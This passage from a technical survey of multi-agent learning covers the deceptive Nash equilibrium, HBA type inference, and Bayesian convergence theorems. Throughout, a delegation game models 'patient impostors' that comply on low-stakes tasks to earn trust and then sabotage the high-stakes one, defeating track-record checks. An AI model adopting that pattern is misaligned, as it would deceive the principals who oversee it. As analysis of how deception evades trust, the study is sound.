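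Now suppose that player 2 receives a noisy signal of player 1's random step before acting, and adds a multiple c of this signal to its own exploration. Player 1's cost then changes partly because of its own step and partly because of player 2's matching one, but player 1 attributes the whole change to itself. On average, the slope it estimates is

∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁,

plus an error that shrinks with δ. The first term is how player 1's cost changes with its own action, and the second is a bias from player 2's action. The matrix Γ describes how closely the leaked signal follows player 1's steps. Making the exploratory steps smaller doesn't remove the bias.

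If c is not too large, learning still converges at the usual rate, but to a different point, which Tang and colleagues call the deceptive Nash equilibrium. In their example, two players divide their demand between two shared resources, and each player's cost is higher when the other uses the same resource. Player 2 intercepts the signal in 75% of rounds and uses c = 0.8. Player 1 learns as though its own demand were more costly than it is, so it cuts its use of the resources from (0.67, 2) to about (0.48, 1.44). Player 2 increases its use from (2.67, 1) to about (2.76, 1.26), and its cost falls by about 1.15. These figures imply that player 1's cost rises by about 0.8. Player 1 could recover about 0.2 of this by responding optimally to player 2's new average action, but under its biased estimates it has nothing to gain.

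Player 2 needs only a signal correlated with player 1's current exploration. It never alters player 1's observations or hides its own costs. The attack depends on that correlation, so it fails if player 1 draws a new random step after the leak, if player 1 privately reverses its step half of the time, or if the signal reaches player 2 one round late. In simulations, each of these changes returned play to near the original equilibrium. The theorem covers games with a particular smooth structure and no changing state or private types, so it does not directly apply to the delegation game.

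## Can an agent work out the others' types by watching them?

An agent can list the types its partner might have, use the partner's actions to judge which are likely, and plan accordingly, whereas a no-regret learner never estimates its partner's type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy designed a method of this kind, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), to control one player in a stochastic Bayesian game. The name refers to Harsanyi's types and the Bellman equation.

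### How HBA works

With one partner, HBA proceeds as follows.

1. The designer supplies a library of hypothesised types. Each type t is a program that gives the probability π(a | H, t) of the partner's action a after history H. The designer also supplies a prior b₀(t).
2. After each step, HBA updates its belief by Bayes' rule, b(t | H) = L(H | t) b₀(t) / Σ L(H | t′) b₀(t′), where the sum runs over the library. The likelihood L(H | t) measures how well type t fits the partner's actions so far.
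3. For each of its own actions x in the current state s, HBA calculates an expected payoff:

E(x | H) = Σₜ b(t | H) Σₐ π(a | H, t) Q(x, a | H),

Q(x, a | H) = u(s, x, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, x, a) max E(x′ | H, x, a, s′).

The last sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum is over HBA's next action x′.

4. HBA takes the action with the highest expected payoff and chooses at random if there is a tie.

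With several partners, HBA normally treats their types as independent. The recursion in step 3 covers every possible future, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Implementations therefore stop at a fixed depth or sample some of the futures.

In the original version, HBA plans every future step with its current belief. Albrecht and colleagues later let the belief change inside the recursion, as in the formula above, so that HBA takes into account what it might learn from each action. In the earlier example with one low-stakes round, where six partners in ten are hasty impostors, the later version delegates the first task as a test, for an expected payoff of 3.8. The original version plans the final round with the probability of an impostor still at 0.6, whatever happens in the first. It therefore counts only the immediate loss of 0.2 from delegating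 the first task, so it works alone in both rounds and earns 0.

### Foraging robots and exhibition visitors

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tested HBA in a simulated foraging task. Players move around a grid and collect food items. Each player and each item has a level, and players standing next to an item can load it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A player that helps to load an item receives a reward equal to the item's level, and it loses 0.01 on each step when it doesn't help to load one.

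In the hardest test, HBA and two partners had to collect eight items on a ten-by-ten grid. HBA's library held four simple rules, such as "go to the closest item", for partners who could see the whole grid. The real partners either followed these rules with limited sight or were learning programs, and one in five switched types at random every 10 to 30 steps. The library therefore contained none of the true types, but HBA still completed the task in 83% of 1,000 runs, compared with 73% to 75% for three learning algorithms that had no library. In the runs it completed, it also earned more than twice as much per step as they did. Six people played the same 1,000 games and completed all of them. The best of them earned more per step than even a version of HBA that always knew its partners' types, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute partly to people's greater planning ability.

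They also ran an experiment with 427 visitors to a public science exhibition in 2012. Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a learning algorithm that counts the opponent's past actions. The order was random, and visitors were not told which opponent was which.

A total of 186 visitors played the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. HBA's library contained five types, including tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In more than 28% of its games, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with the comparison algorithm. HBA could predict how a visitor would react to cooperation before HBA had tried cooperating, because each type in the library specifies a response to every history.

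The other 241 visitors played rock, paper, scissors. HBA's winning rate was 53.71%, against 43.98% for the comparison algorithm, although average total payoffs did not differ significantly in either game. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute the higher winning rate to HBA's faster recognition of changes in behaviour. They also report that visitors switched types about every two and a half rounds, but that figure comes from HBA's own beliefs, so it is weak evidence that people have several simple types rather than one complicated one.

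### Three ways to weigh the evidence

HBA's formula for belief leaves the likelihood L(H | t) open. Write aₖ for the partner's action at step k and Hₖ for the history before it. The standard choice, the product posterior, multiplies the probabilities that the type gave to the observed actions:

L(H | t) = π(a₁ | H₁, t) × π(a₂ | H₂, t) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of the observed actions under each type is correct when the partner keeps one type throughout, but it can fail when the type changes. In an example from Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the partner's type is drawn at random at every step, with equal probability. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has a likelihood of 0 because one of those actions is impossible under it, so Bayes' rule divides 0 by 0.

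The sum posterior adds the same probabilities instead:

L(H | t) = π(a₁ | H₁, t) + π(a₂ | H₂, t) + …

In the example, the two sums count how often each action occurred, and the belief approaches the correct value of one half for each type. The exhibition experiment used a version that gives recent actions more weight.

The sum posterior can be wrong when the partner's type is fixed. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the library contains this type and one that plays A or B with equal probability. After n steps, the sums are n and n/2, so with a uniform prior the beliefs stay at 2/3 and 1/3 however long play continues, when they should be 1 and 0. Under the product posterior, the likelihoods are 1 and (1/2)ⁿ, and after ten steps the belief in the true type exceeds 0.999.

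Albrecht and Ramamoorthy identify two quantities that must approach 0 for the sum posterior to converge to the true type distribution. Average overlap measures how much probability the types give to the observed actions when more than one type could have produced them. Average stochasticity measures how random the types are, from 0 for types that never randomise to 1 for types that choose evenly among all actions. In the example with beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3, overlap is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and stochasticity is 0.5. Stochasticity can fall over time when programs explore less as they learn. The designer is supposed to keep overlap low by leaving out similar types.

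The proof also needs a uniform prior, a condition missing from the theorem. In the earlier example of a partner that switches between always-A and always-B, suppose the two types have priors of 0.7 and 0.3. Their sums grow at the same rate, so the belief stays near 0.7 and 0.3 instead of approaching one half each.

Neither formula can learn that the types of different partners are linked. Suppose chance always gives two partners opposite types, so that each plays A half of the time. A sum posterior that treats the partners separately gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of types, though two of them never occur. The correlated posterior multiplies the probabilities of the partners' actions within each step, then adds the results over the steps. It gives the two real combinations probability 1/2 each. It is guaranteed to learn under the same conditions as the sum posterior,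 but it needs a probability for every combination of types. With five partners and ten types for each, that means 100,000 numbers instead of 50.

The delegation game should use the product posterior, since a partner keeps its type. The sum posterior would give too little weight to sabotage. Suppose the library contains an ally that always complies, with prior 0.7, and a hasty impostor, with prior 0.3. The partner completes nine tasks and sabotages the tenth. The sums, weighted by the priors, are 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the belief that the partner is an impostor is only 0.3/6.6, or about 0.05. The principal would then delegate the high-stakes task, even though an ally never sabotages. The product posterior would give 0/0, which at least shows that no type in the library fits.

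### Correct predictions without the type

If the true type is fixed and in the library, and every type in the library has a positive prior, HBA with the product posterior eventually predicts the rest of play almost correctly. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy showed this by extending a theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. It does not follow that HBA will eventually identify the others' types, as Albrecht and colleagues show with a small example. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had drawn that conclusion from the same theorem in their original paper.

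A partner chooses between C and D. It plays C as long as HBA played C in the previous round. If HBA plays D, the partner switches to D forever with probability λ, which is 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. If HBA never plays D, it predicts every move correctly but learns nothing about λ. If HBA plays D once and the partner switches, HBA's belief that λ = 0.5 rises from 1/2, under a uniform prior, to 5/6. The belief stays there because both types now play D whatever happens, so HBA predicts every later move correctly without becoming certain of the type.

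The general reason takes two lines to prove. For any two types t and t′ in the library, the product posterior gives

b(t | H) / b(t′ | H) = b₀(t) / b₀(t′) × [π(a₁ | H₁, t) / π(a₁ | H₁, t′)] × [π(a₂ | H₂, t) / π(a₂ | H₂, t′)] × …

If the two types act alike at every history reached, every ratio in square brackets is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however long the record is. The sum posterior also leaves the odds unchanged, because the two types' sums are equal. Evidence can rule out other types and so raise the probability of both t and t′, but it can't change the odds between them.

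Given enough time, an agent can tell two types apart from even a tiny difference in behaviour. Suppose three partners in ten are impostors who sabotage each low-stakes task with probability 0.01. Each completed task multiplies the odds of facing an impostor by 0.99. The odds start at 3 to 7, and the principal will delegate the high-stakes task only once they fall below 1 to 5, which happens after 76 completed low-stakes tasks. If the impostors never sabotaged low-stakes tasks, no number of completed tasks would lower the odds.

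### The patient impostor

Now suppose three in ten partners are patient impostors. The principal uses HBA with a library of two types, "always comply" and "always sabotage", with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. The library leaves out patient impostors, so one completed task convinces the principal that it has an ally, as happens when a training distribution leaves them out. The principal expects to earn 10 by delegating the final task, but the true expected payoff is −8.

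Adding "comply, then sabotage at high stakes" to the library fixes the model. But the new type and the ally act alike in every low-stakes round, so the odds between them in those rounds come entirely from the prior. The designer may know that 30% of partners are impostors but not how many of those are hasty and how many are patient.

| Prior for ally, hasty, patient | Belief in an impostor after one completed task | Final round | True expected total if all impostors are patient |
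|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0 | Delegates | N − 8 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.125 | Delegates | N − 8 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.22 | Works alone | N |
| 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | Works alone | N |

The decision changes when the prior probability of patient impostors passes 0.14. The advice to keep overlap low could make matters worse, because allies and patient impostors overlap completely in the low-stakes rounds. A designer who removed one of them as redundant might remove the type that matters most.

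Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting HBA's prior in 78 small repeated games, in which each player ranks four outcomes from 1 to 4. They gave HBA ten possible types for the other player, including the true one. HBA often recognised the true type within three to five rounds, but the prior still significantly affected its long-term payoffs. The prior influenced HBA's first moves, and the other player adapted to those moves. Planning further ahead reduced the prior's effect in some cases and increased it in others.

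One method that consistently increased HBA's payoffs weights each type by the most HBA could earn against it in the first five rounds, raised to the tenth power. In the delegation game with four low-stakes rounds, the principal can earn 14 with a known ally and 4 with a known patient impostor, so the method gives the ally 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000, times as much weight. This optimism did little harm in the 78 games, where HBA soon detected its mistakes and no outcome was disastrous, but in the delegation game it leads to the expected loss of 8.

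The convergence theorem does not prevent this, because it guarantees that predictions eventually become accurate but not how soon. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note that their convergence results are asymptotic, and they leave useful error bounds for finite times as an open question. Suppose the principal's library contains the patient impostor with a prior of 0.05, and its partner is of that type. The principal's belief stays at 0.05 however many low-stakes rounds they play. It then delegates the final task with an expected payoff of 7 and loses 50. Its belief jumps to 1, and it would predict the same partner's behaviour correctly in another game, which is consistent with the theorem but comes after the loss.

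### When the library is wrong

The theorem also assumes that the true type is in the library, which a designer can rarely know. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore asked when HBA can complete a task even if the types in its library are wrong. They gave HBA a payoff of 1 for reaching a terminal state and 0 otherwise, and compared it with an ideal version that always knows the true types.

A wrong library can be harmless. Suppose the task ends when HBA chooses the same action as its partner, who alternates between left and right, starting with left. The library contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", each of which is wrong about half the time. Both types predict that the partner will choose right at the second step, so HBA matches the partner by then. If the library contains only "right, left, repeated", HBA chooses the opposite of its partner every time and never finishes,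 although it always predicts success on the next move. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a library critical if it can trap HBA in a loop like this.

They define four guarantees, from weak to strong:

- if the ideal version has some chance of completing the task, so does HBA;
- if the ideal version is certain to complete it, so is HBA;
- any minimum probability of completion that holds for the ideal version also holds for HBA;
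- any minimum probability of completion within a given number of steps that holds for the ideal version also holds for HBA.

The first three guarantees require that the library not be critical and that HBA's choices stay close to the ideal version's, with a stricter standard of closeness for each guarantee. For the third, HBA may choose only actions that the ideal version might also have chosen. The two then have equal chances of completion without discounting, and with discounting their chances fall within the same range.

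The fourth guarantee holds if there is a probabilistic bisimulation between the two processes. This is a way of grouping states so that both processes start in the same group, move between groups with the same probabilities, and reach terminal states together. Efficient algorithms can check for one, but the check needs the partner's true types, so it can't certify a library for an unknown partner.

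The guarantees also concern only completion. The delegation game always ends after N + 1 rounds, so all four guarantees hold for HBA with any library, including the one with which the principal loses 8.

HBA's beliefs can't reveal that the whole library is wrong, because they only compare its types with one another. Albrecht and colleagues describe them as "no measure of truth" and propose a statistical test that HBA can run during play. In their example, a partner chooses among three actions at each of five steps, and the hypothesised type gave the chosen actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. None of these actions was impossible for that type, so they don't rule out the hypothesis. One of their scores divides the probability of each observed action by the probability of the most likely action at that step and averages the results. This partner scores 0.47, while a partner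 of the hypothesised type would score 0.81 on average. The test generates many sequences of actions from the hypothesised type to estimate how much such scores normally vary, and rejects the type if the observed score is too unusual.

This can detect a partner whose behaviour fits nothing in the library, but not a patient impostor before the final round, because the impostor's record until then fits "always comply" perfectly.

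### How far to trust a belief

An agent that suspects its beliefs may be wrong can choose to act on them only partly. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) measures the resulting losses by comparing a policy's payoff with the best possible payoff against the partner's true type. The largest shortfall is the missed opportunity when the belief is correct, and the risk when the belief may be wrong.

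Their first example is matching pennies, in which player 1 earns 1 if the two players' coins match and −1 if they don't. With probability λ, player 1 plays the best response to its belief about how likely player 2 is to play heads. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin, which guarantees an average of 0. If the belief is correct, player 1 earns on average at most 1 − λ less than it could have. If player 1 is certain that player 2 will play tails, but player 2 always plays heads, player 1 earns −λ on average when it could have earned 1, so the risk is 1 + λ.

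No policy can do better on both measures. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 is certain to play tails. To fall at most 1 − λ short if this belief is correct, player 1 must play heads with probability at most (1 − λ)/2. If player 2 actually plays heads, player 1 then earns at most −λ and falls at least 1 + λ short.

Li and colleagues extend the analysis to other one-shot games. Let μ be the largest average gain or loss player 1 can face against a type in the library, ν the least its best response earns against any of them, and η the largest distance between two types, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. Mixing the best response with a safe policy then misses a gain of at most (1 − λ)(μ − ν) and has a risk of at most (1 − λ)(μ − ν) + λμη. In matching pennies, μ = 1, ν = 0 and η = 2, so the bounds are again 1 − λ and 1 + λ.

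In stochastic Bayesian games, a simple mixture is harder to analyse because each action changes the later states. Li and colleagues calculate the value of each action twice, once with the believed types and once with worst-case types. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted average of the two values, with weight λ on the value for the believed types. Li and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that differ by factors depending on the discount factor γ. The upper bounds are loose. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0, the bound on missed opportunity is more than 400 times the largest one-step reward, although the values of any two policies differ by at most 20 times that reward. In simulations of a ranger protecting elephants from poachers, with states based on recorded elephant movements, they again found a trade-off between exploiting beliefs about the poachers and playing safe.

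In the final round of the delegation game, this method can protect a principal whose library omits the patient impostor. The principal is certain that its partner is an ally, but it still gives weight 1 − λ to the possibility of an impostor. Delegating is worth 10λ − 50(1 − λ), which is positive only if λ is above 5/6. Distrust of 1/6 therefore has the same effect as believing with probability 1/6 that the partner is an impostor. The principal no longer needs the right type in its library, but the designer still has to choose λ, and a record of completed low-stakes tasks is no more help in choosing λ than it was in choosing the prior.

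## Do agents that learn about one another settle into equilibrium?

HBA controls one agent, whose designer supplies a library of types for the others. If every agent in a game learns this way, each agent's prior has to cover partners that are also learning and planning. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such agents approach equilibrium if their priors meet one condition.

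In one model, the same players repeat a one-shot game forever and discount later payoffs. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees all past actions, but doesn't need to know the others' payoffs. It starts with a prior over the others' policies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to its beliefs. If each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the policies the others really use, then the players' predictions become accurate and their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need a common prior, because they have beliefs directly about one another's policies and don't have to derive those policies from payoffs.

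### Steps of the proof

1. Suppose a player gives its partner's true policy a prior probability of w. The player's overall probability for any sequence of partner actions is then at least w times the true probability. The ratio of the true probability to the player's probability can therefore never exceed 1/w.
2. Bad forecasts push this ratio up. If w = 0.05, the ratio can't exceed 20. Each time the player gives probability 1/2 to an action that the partner is certain to take, the ratio doubles, so this can happen at most four times. If the partner randomises, a similar limit holds on average. Large errors must therefore become rare, and the player's forecast of all future play approaches the truth.
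3. Each player is playing a best response to forecasts that are now nearly correct. The result is close to a subjective equilibrium, in which every player responds optimally to beliefs that are correct about everything it will observe but may be wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes.
4. The last step turns this into a Nash equilibrium. As Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, describes it, the proof changes each player's policy after histories that never occur, so that it matches what the other player believes. Actual play stays the same, and the beliefs are now correct everywhere.

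Kalai and Lehrer's actual condition is weaker than a grain of truth. A prior may assign probability 0 to the true policy as long as it does not rule out any pattern of play that can occur.

### What the theorem leaves open

The players may settle into a bad equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma from the exhibition experiment, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each player believes its partner follows one of two policies. One always defects, and the other, a trigger policy, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. Let p be the prior probability of the trigger policy. The expected discounted payoff is 30p + 9(1 − p) for cooperating in the first round and 14p + 10(1 − p) for defecting, so a player cooperates if p is above 1/17. Two players with p = 0.1 therefore cooperate forever,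 while two with p = 0.05 defect forever and earn a third as much. Both priors contain a grain of truth, and in both cases the players' predictions are correct from the second round onward.

The theorem also sets no deadline for accurate predictions, so it could not protect the principal that gave a patient impostor a prior probability of 0.05. The example above allows at most four bad forecasts but does not restrict when they occur. Sabotaging the final task raises the ratio from 1 to 20, which uses up the whole allowance at once.

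Finally, players may stay wrong about how others would respond to moves they never make. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma gives probability 0.95 to the trigger policy and 0.05 to a partner who always cooperates. It expects 30 from cooperating throughout. Defecting to test the partner is worth 5 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 50) = 15.8, so the player never defects. Its belief stays at 0.95 because both policies cooperate with a cooperator. If the partner would in fact cooperate whatever the player did, the player could have earned 5 per round by always defecting, instead of 3. The pair's policies are then not a Nash equilibrium, but their actions are the same as in an equilibrium between two trigger policies.

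### When the best response is not in the prior

The two policies in the prisoner's dilemma example were chosen so that one of them is a best response to any prior over the two. Each player's real policy is therefore one that the other considered possible. Adding tit for tat as a third policy breaks this property. A player who thinks its partner may be using tit for tat might want to restore cooperation after a defection by cooperating while the partner is still retaliating, but none of the three policies does this.

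A prior can't avoid the problem by covering every possible policy. Nachbar shows that for any method of forecasting a partner who chooses between left and right, there is a policy that makes the forecast off by at least 1/2 in every round. This policy always goes left when the method gives left a probability of at most 1/2, and right otherwise.

Nachbar therefore asks whether a restricted set of policies could work. He wants players to be able to learn any policy in the set, and he wants the set to contain a best response to their beliefs. He also requires the set to be neutral, so that the modeller does not build an equilibrium into it. Neutrality means that:

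- the set does not depend on the payoffs;
- it treats players alike and actions alike;
- if it contains a policy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same policy with two actions swapped;
- giving a player more actions does not shrink the set;
- for every policy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic policy that always picks one of the actions the first might have picked.

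Sets of policies defined by a limit on complexity, such as all those a finite program can carry out, are neutral. Nachbar proves that if neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any other) and both are sufficiently impatient, no beliefs can meet both requirements for both players. For some games, including matching pennies and rock, paper, scissors, the result holds however patient the players are.

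In matching pennies, suppose player 1 wants the coins to match. For any deterministic policy player 1 uses, there is a policy for player 2 that wins every round. If player 1's policy is in player 1's set, neutrality puts that winning policy in player 2's set. But if player 1 could learn to predict the winning policy, it would do better by playing differently against it, so its original policy was not a best response. Randomising doesn't help, because when a randomised policy is optimal, so is every deterministic policy it might produce, and neutrality puts one of those in player 1's set.

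Nachbar's example has three policies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss in every round. Suppose each player gives each policy a probability of 1/3, and both play heads in the first round. Player 1 now gives probability 2/3 to "always heads" and 1/3 to the coin toss, so it expects heads again with probability 5/6 and plays heads. Player 2 reasons the same way but wants a mismatch, so it switches to tails. Player 1 has now seen both heads and tails, which only the coin toss can produce. It believes its choice makes no difference, so it may as well keep playing heads. Player 2 keeps playing tails, and player 1 loses every round from the second onward while believing that its opponent is tossing a coin.

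In the published version, Nachbar (1997) summarises the result by saying that each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the theorem to a more general diversity condition. These results show that caution and rationality are not enough to ensure that learning succeeds, but not that it must fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that convergence only requires players to be able to learn optimal play, whereas Nachbar requires them to be able to learn every policy in the set. Norman shows that the weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The obstacle is therefore less serious for agents who want to match each other than for agents who want to outguess each other.

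### Private payoffs and prediction

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, dropped the assumption that players use Bayes' rule and let them forecast in any way from the actions they have seen. Two players play a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which both players give every action a positive probability in every equilibrium. Before the first round, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution that both players know. The payoffs then stay fixed, and each player sees only its own, which are its type. The players are fully rational and may have any discount factors below 1.

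If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. That player's average squared forecasting error does not approach 0, and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium.

Foster and Young illustrate this with matching pennies for prizes. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who played heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose first that they care only about the current round. If A is sure to play tails because it expects tails from B, and B predicts this correctly, then B plays heads and A's forecast was wrong. For both forecasts to be good, the players must randomise, which a rational player does only if it is exactly indifferent. If B expects heads from A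 with probability 0.127, it is indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake),

where u is B's payoff. By any given round, only finitely many records of play are possible, so B can have only finitely many forecasts. Its payoffs could be any numbers in a range, and the chance that they satisfy one of these equations exactly is 0.

The proof for patient players has three steps. First, the game is nearly zero-sum and each player can get about 0 by tossing a coin, so two players who predict each other well can each expect only about 0. Second, if one player were almost certain to take some action, the other could exploit this and earn more, so both must randomise over arbitrarily long stretches of rounds. Third, a player who randomises throughout a long stretch must be indifferent between always playing heads and always playing tails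 during it. Raising both of the player's payoffs for heads by the same amount would make always playing heads strictly better, so at most one value of this amount leaves the player indifferent, and that value is drawn with probability 0.

A player who knows the distribution of types can still make forecasts that are wrong for almost every individual opponent, even if they are correct on average over all the opponents who would have produced the same record of play. An outside observer may not notice these errors, because the long-run frequencies of the players' actions can still approach those of the equilibrium. This happens in matching pennies when each player responds to how often the other has played heads and tails.

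### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a class of policies that includes every policy a computer program can carry out, as well as best responses to priors over the class itself. If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes. Leike and colleagues instead give their agents a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "given this input, does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output.

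Such questions can produce paradoxes. A program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer is wrong. In general, when asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if the probability of 0 is above 1 − p. In the remaining cases, where the probability of 1 is exactly p or the program may never finish, the oracle may give either answer or randomise.

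The class consists of everything that programs with access to this oracle can compute. It contains its own best responses because a program with the oracle can compute a weighted average of all the programs in the class, so an agent's beliefs about the others are in the class, and such a program can also compute the value of each action under those beliefs. To choose between actions α and β, whose values V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2 and queries the oracle on whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If V(α) is 0.7 and V(β) is 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must return yes and the agent takes α. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent randomises between them.

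Nachbar's theorem still applies, so the class can't be neutral. In matching pennies, for any deterministic policy in the class, the class also contains a policy that beats it, so no deterministic policy in the class can be a best response to a prior that covers the whole class. The best responses in the class have to randomise, and any deterministic version of them must lie outside it. Leike and colleagues point out that a deterministic optimal policy always exists but typically can't be computed with the oracle. This is also consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, which holds for almost all payoffs, because programs can compute only countably many payoffs and a continuous distribution gives those a probability of 0.

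### When the game is unknown too

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game, but Leike and colleagues show that Bayesian agents who don't know it may never reach equilibrium, even with a grain of truth. The problem is a "dogmatic prior", which gives a very high probability to earning 0 forever after any departure from a particular policy. An agent with such a prior keeps to the policy as long as the policy earns something, so the agent never discovers that its belief is false.

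In one example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it, and the winner of each round earns 1 and the loser 0. Agent 1, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. Agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 therefore wins two-thirds of the rounds and agent 2 wins one-third. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but neither does because each believes that changing could leave it worse off.

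Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, rather than averaging over all of them, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Sometimes it draws a hypothesis under which the feared action is harmless, so it tries that action. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use Thompson sampling over their class, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds in any multi-agent environment that a program can compute, including stochastic games. The agents still don't learn what would happen after histories they never see, so they may not reach an equilibrium that is optimal after every history.

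The exploration can lead to large losses. In a single high-stakes delegation round with three impostors in ten, a principal using Thompson sampling draws "ally" with probability 0.7 and then delegates, which has an expected payoff of −8. Its expected payoff for the round is therefore 0.7 × (−8) = −5.6, while a plain Bayesian principal works alone and earns 0. The convergence theorem does not count such losses because it compares policies only from the current history onward.

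### The cost of limit-computability

No ordinary program can replace a reflective oracle, but one of these oracles is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), a longer version of the 2016 paper, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues state that the original did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem because it concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games. They prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over the oracle's class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any known, infinitely repeated game that a program can compute. They also extend the oracle from yes-or-no outputs to larger sets of actions and observations. All the policies in their results are limit-computable.

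Limit-computability is a weak guarantee in practice. Whether a program will ever stop is also limit-computable, because one can run the program, guess "no", and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but while it is "no", there is in general no way to tell whether it will change. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish limit-computable functions, which a program can approximate only to "arbitrary but unknown precision", from functions that it can approximate to a precision chosen in advance.

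The 2016 construction guesses by searching, at stage k, for answers to the first k questions, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ, that are consistent with running the programs for k steps. If the search reaches a dead end, it revises earlier answers. At stage 5, there are already 33⁵, or about 39 million, possible sets of answers to the first five questions. The search revises any one answer only finitely many times, but nothing indicates when the last revision has happened, so an agent that has to move now must act on a provisional answer with no known limit on its error. Wyeth and colleagues describe computability theory as a conceptual tool for solving a problem in game theory, and the result is best read as showing that mutually consistent beliefs over a very large class are possible.

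### Agents that predict themselves

All these agents have beliefs about everything except their own behaviour. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also predicts its own behaviour. Each of its hypotheses describes a "universe", which consists of the agent's own policy and its environment, including any other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on both its actions and its observations.

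An agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what others will choose. Two agents may act alike because they are instances of the same AI model, or because they have independently found the same solution to a task. Suppose two agents play a single prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. One agent believes that, whether it cooperates or defects, its partner will do the same with probability r. It expects 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above 5/7. If the partner is an exact copy, r = 1, and two copies that reason this way both cooperate and earn 3 each.

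The reasoning is controversial. It follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. The more orthodox causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. Defecting earns 2 more if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects, so a causal reasoner defects, and two copies that reason this way earn 1 each.

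In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. This comparison suits a causal reasoner, but not an agent that expects its copy to change along with it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore replace Nash equilibrium with two other concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response under its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal given the actual similarities between the agents.

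Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth. They use reflective oracles to construct a prior that meets this condition and covers every universe a program can compute. The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents take less code to describe than two unrelated ones, so the prior favours some similarity between agents. Because the agents' predictions of one another are consistent, they don't have to stop reasoning about one another at some level, as agents in an interactive POMDP do.

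An agent's beliefs about similarity can be wrong even after play converges to the subjective concept. Suppose an agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cares only about the current round and believes that its partner will match its action with probability r = 0.9, but the partner would cooperate whatever the agent did. The agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates, and its partner does too. As long as the agent keeps its belief about what would happen if it defected, it never defects and so never sees evidence against that belief. It keeps earning 3 per round when it could earn 5.

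## When does an agent gain by hiding its type?

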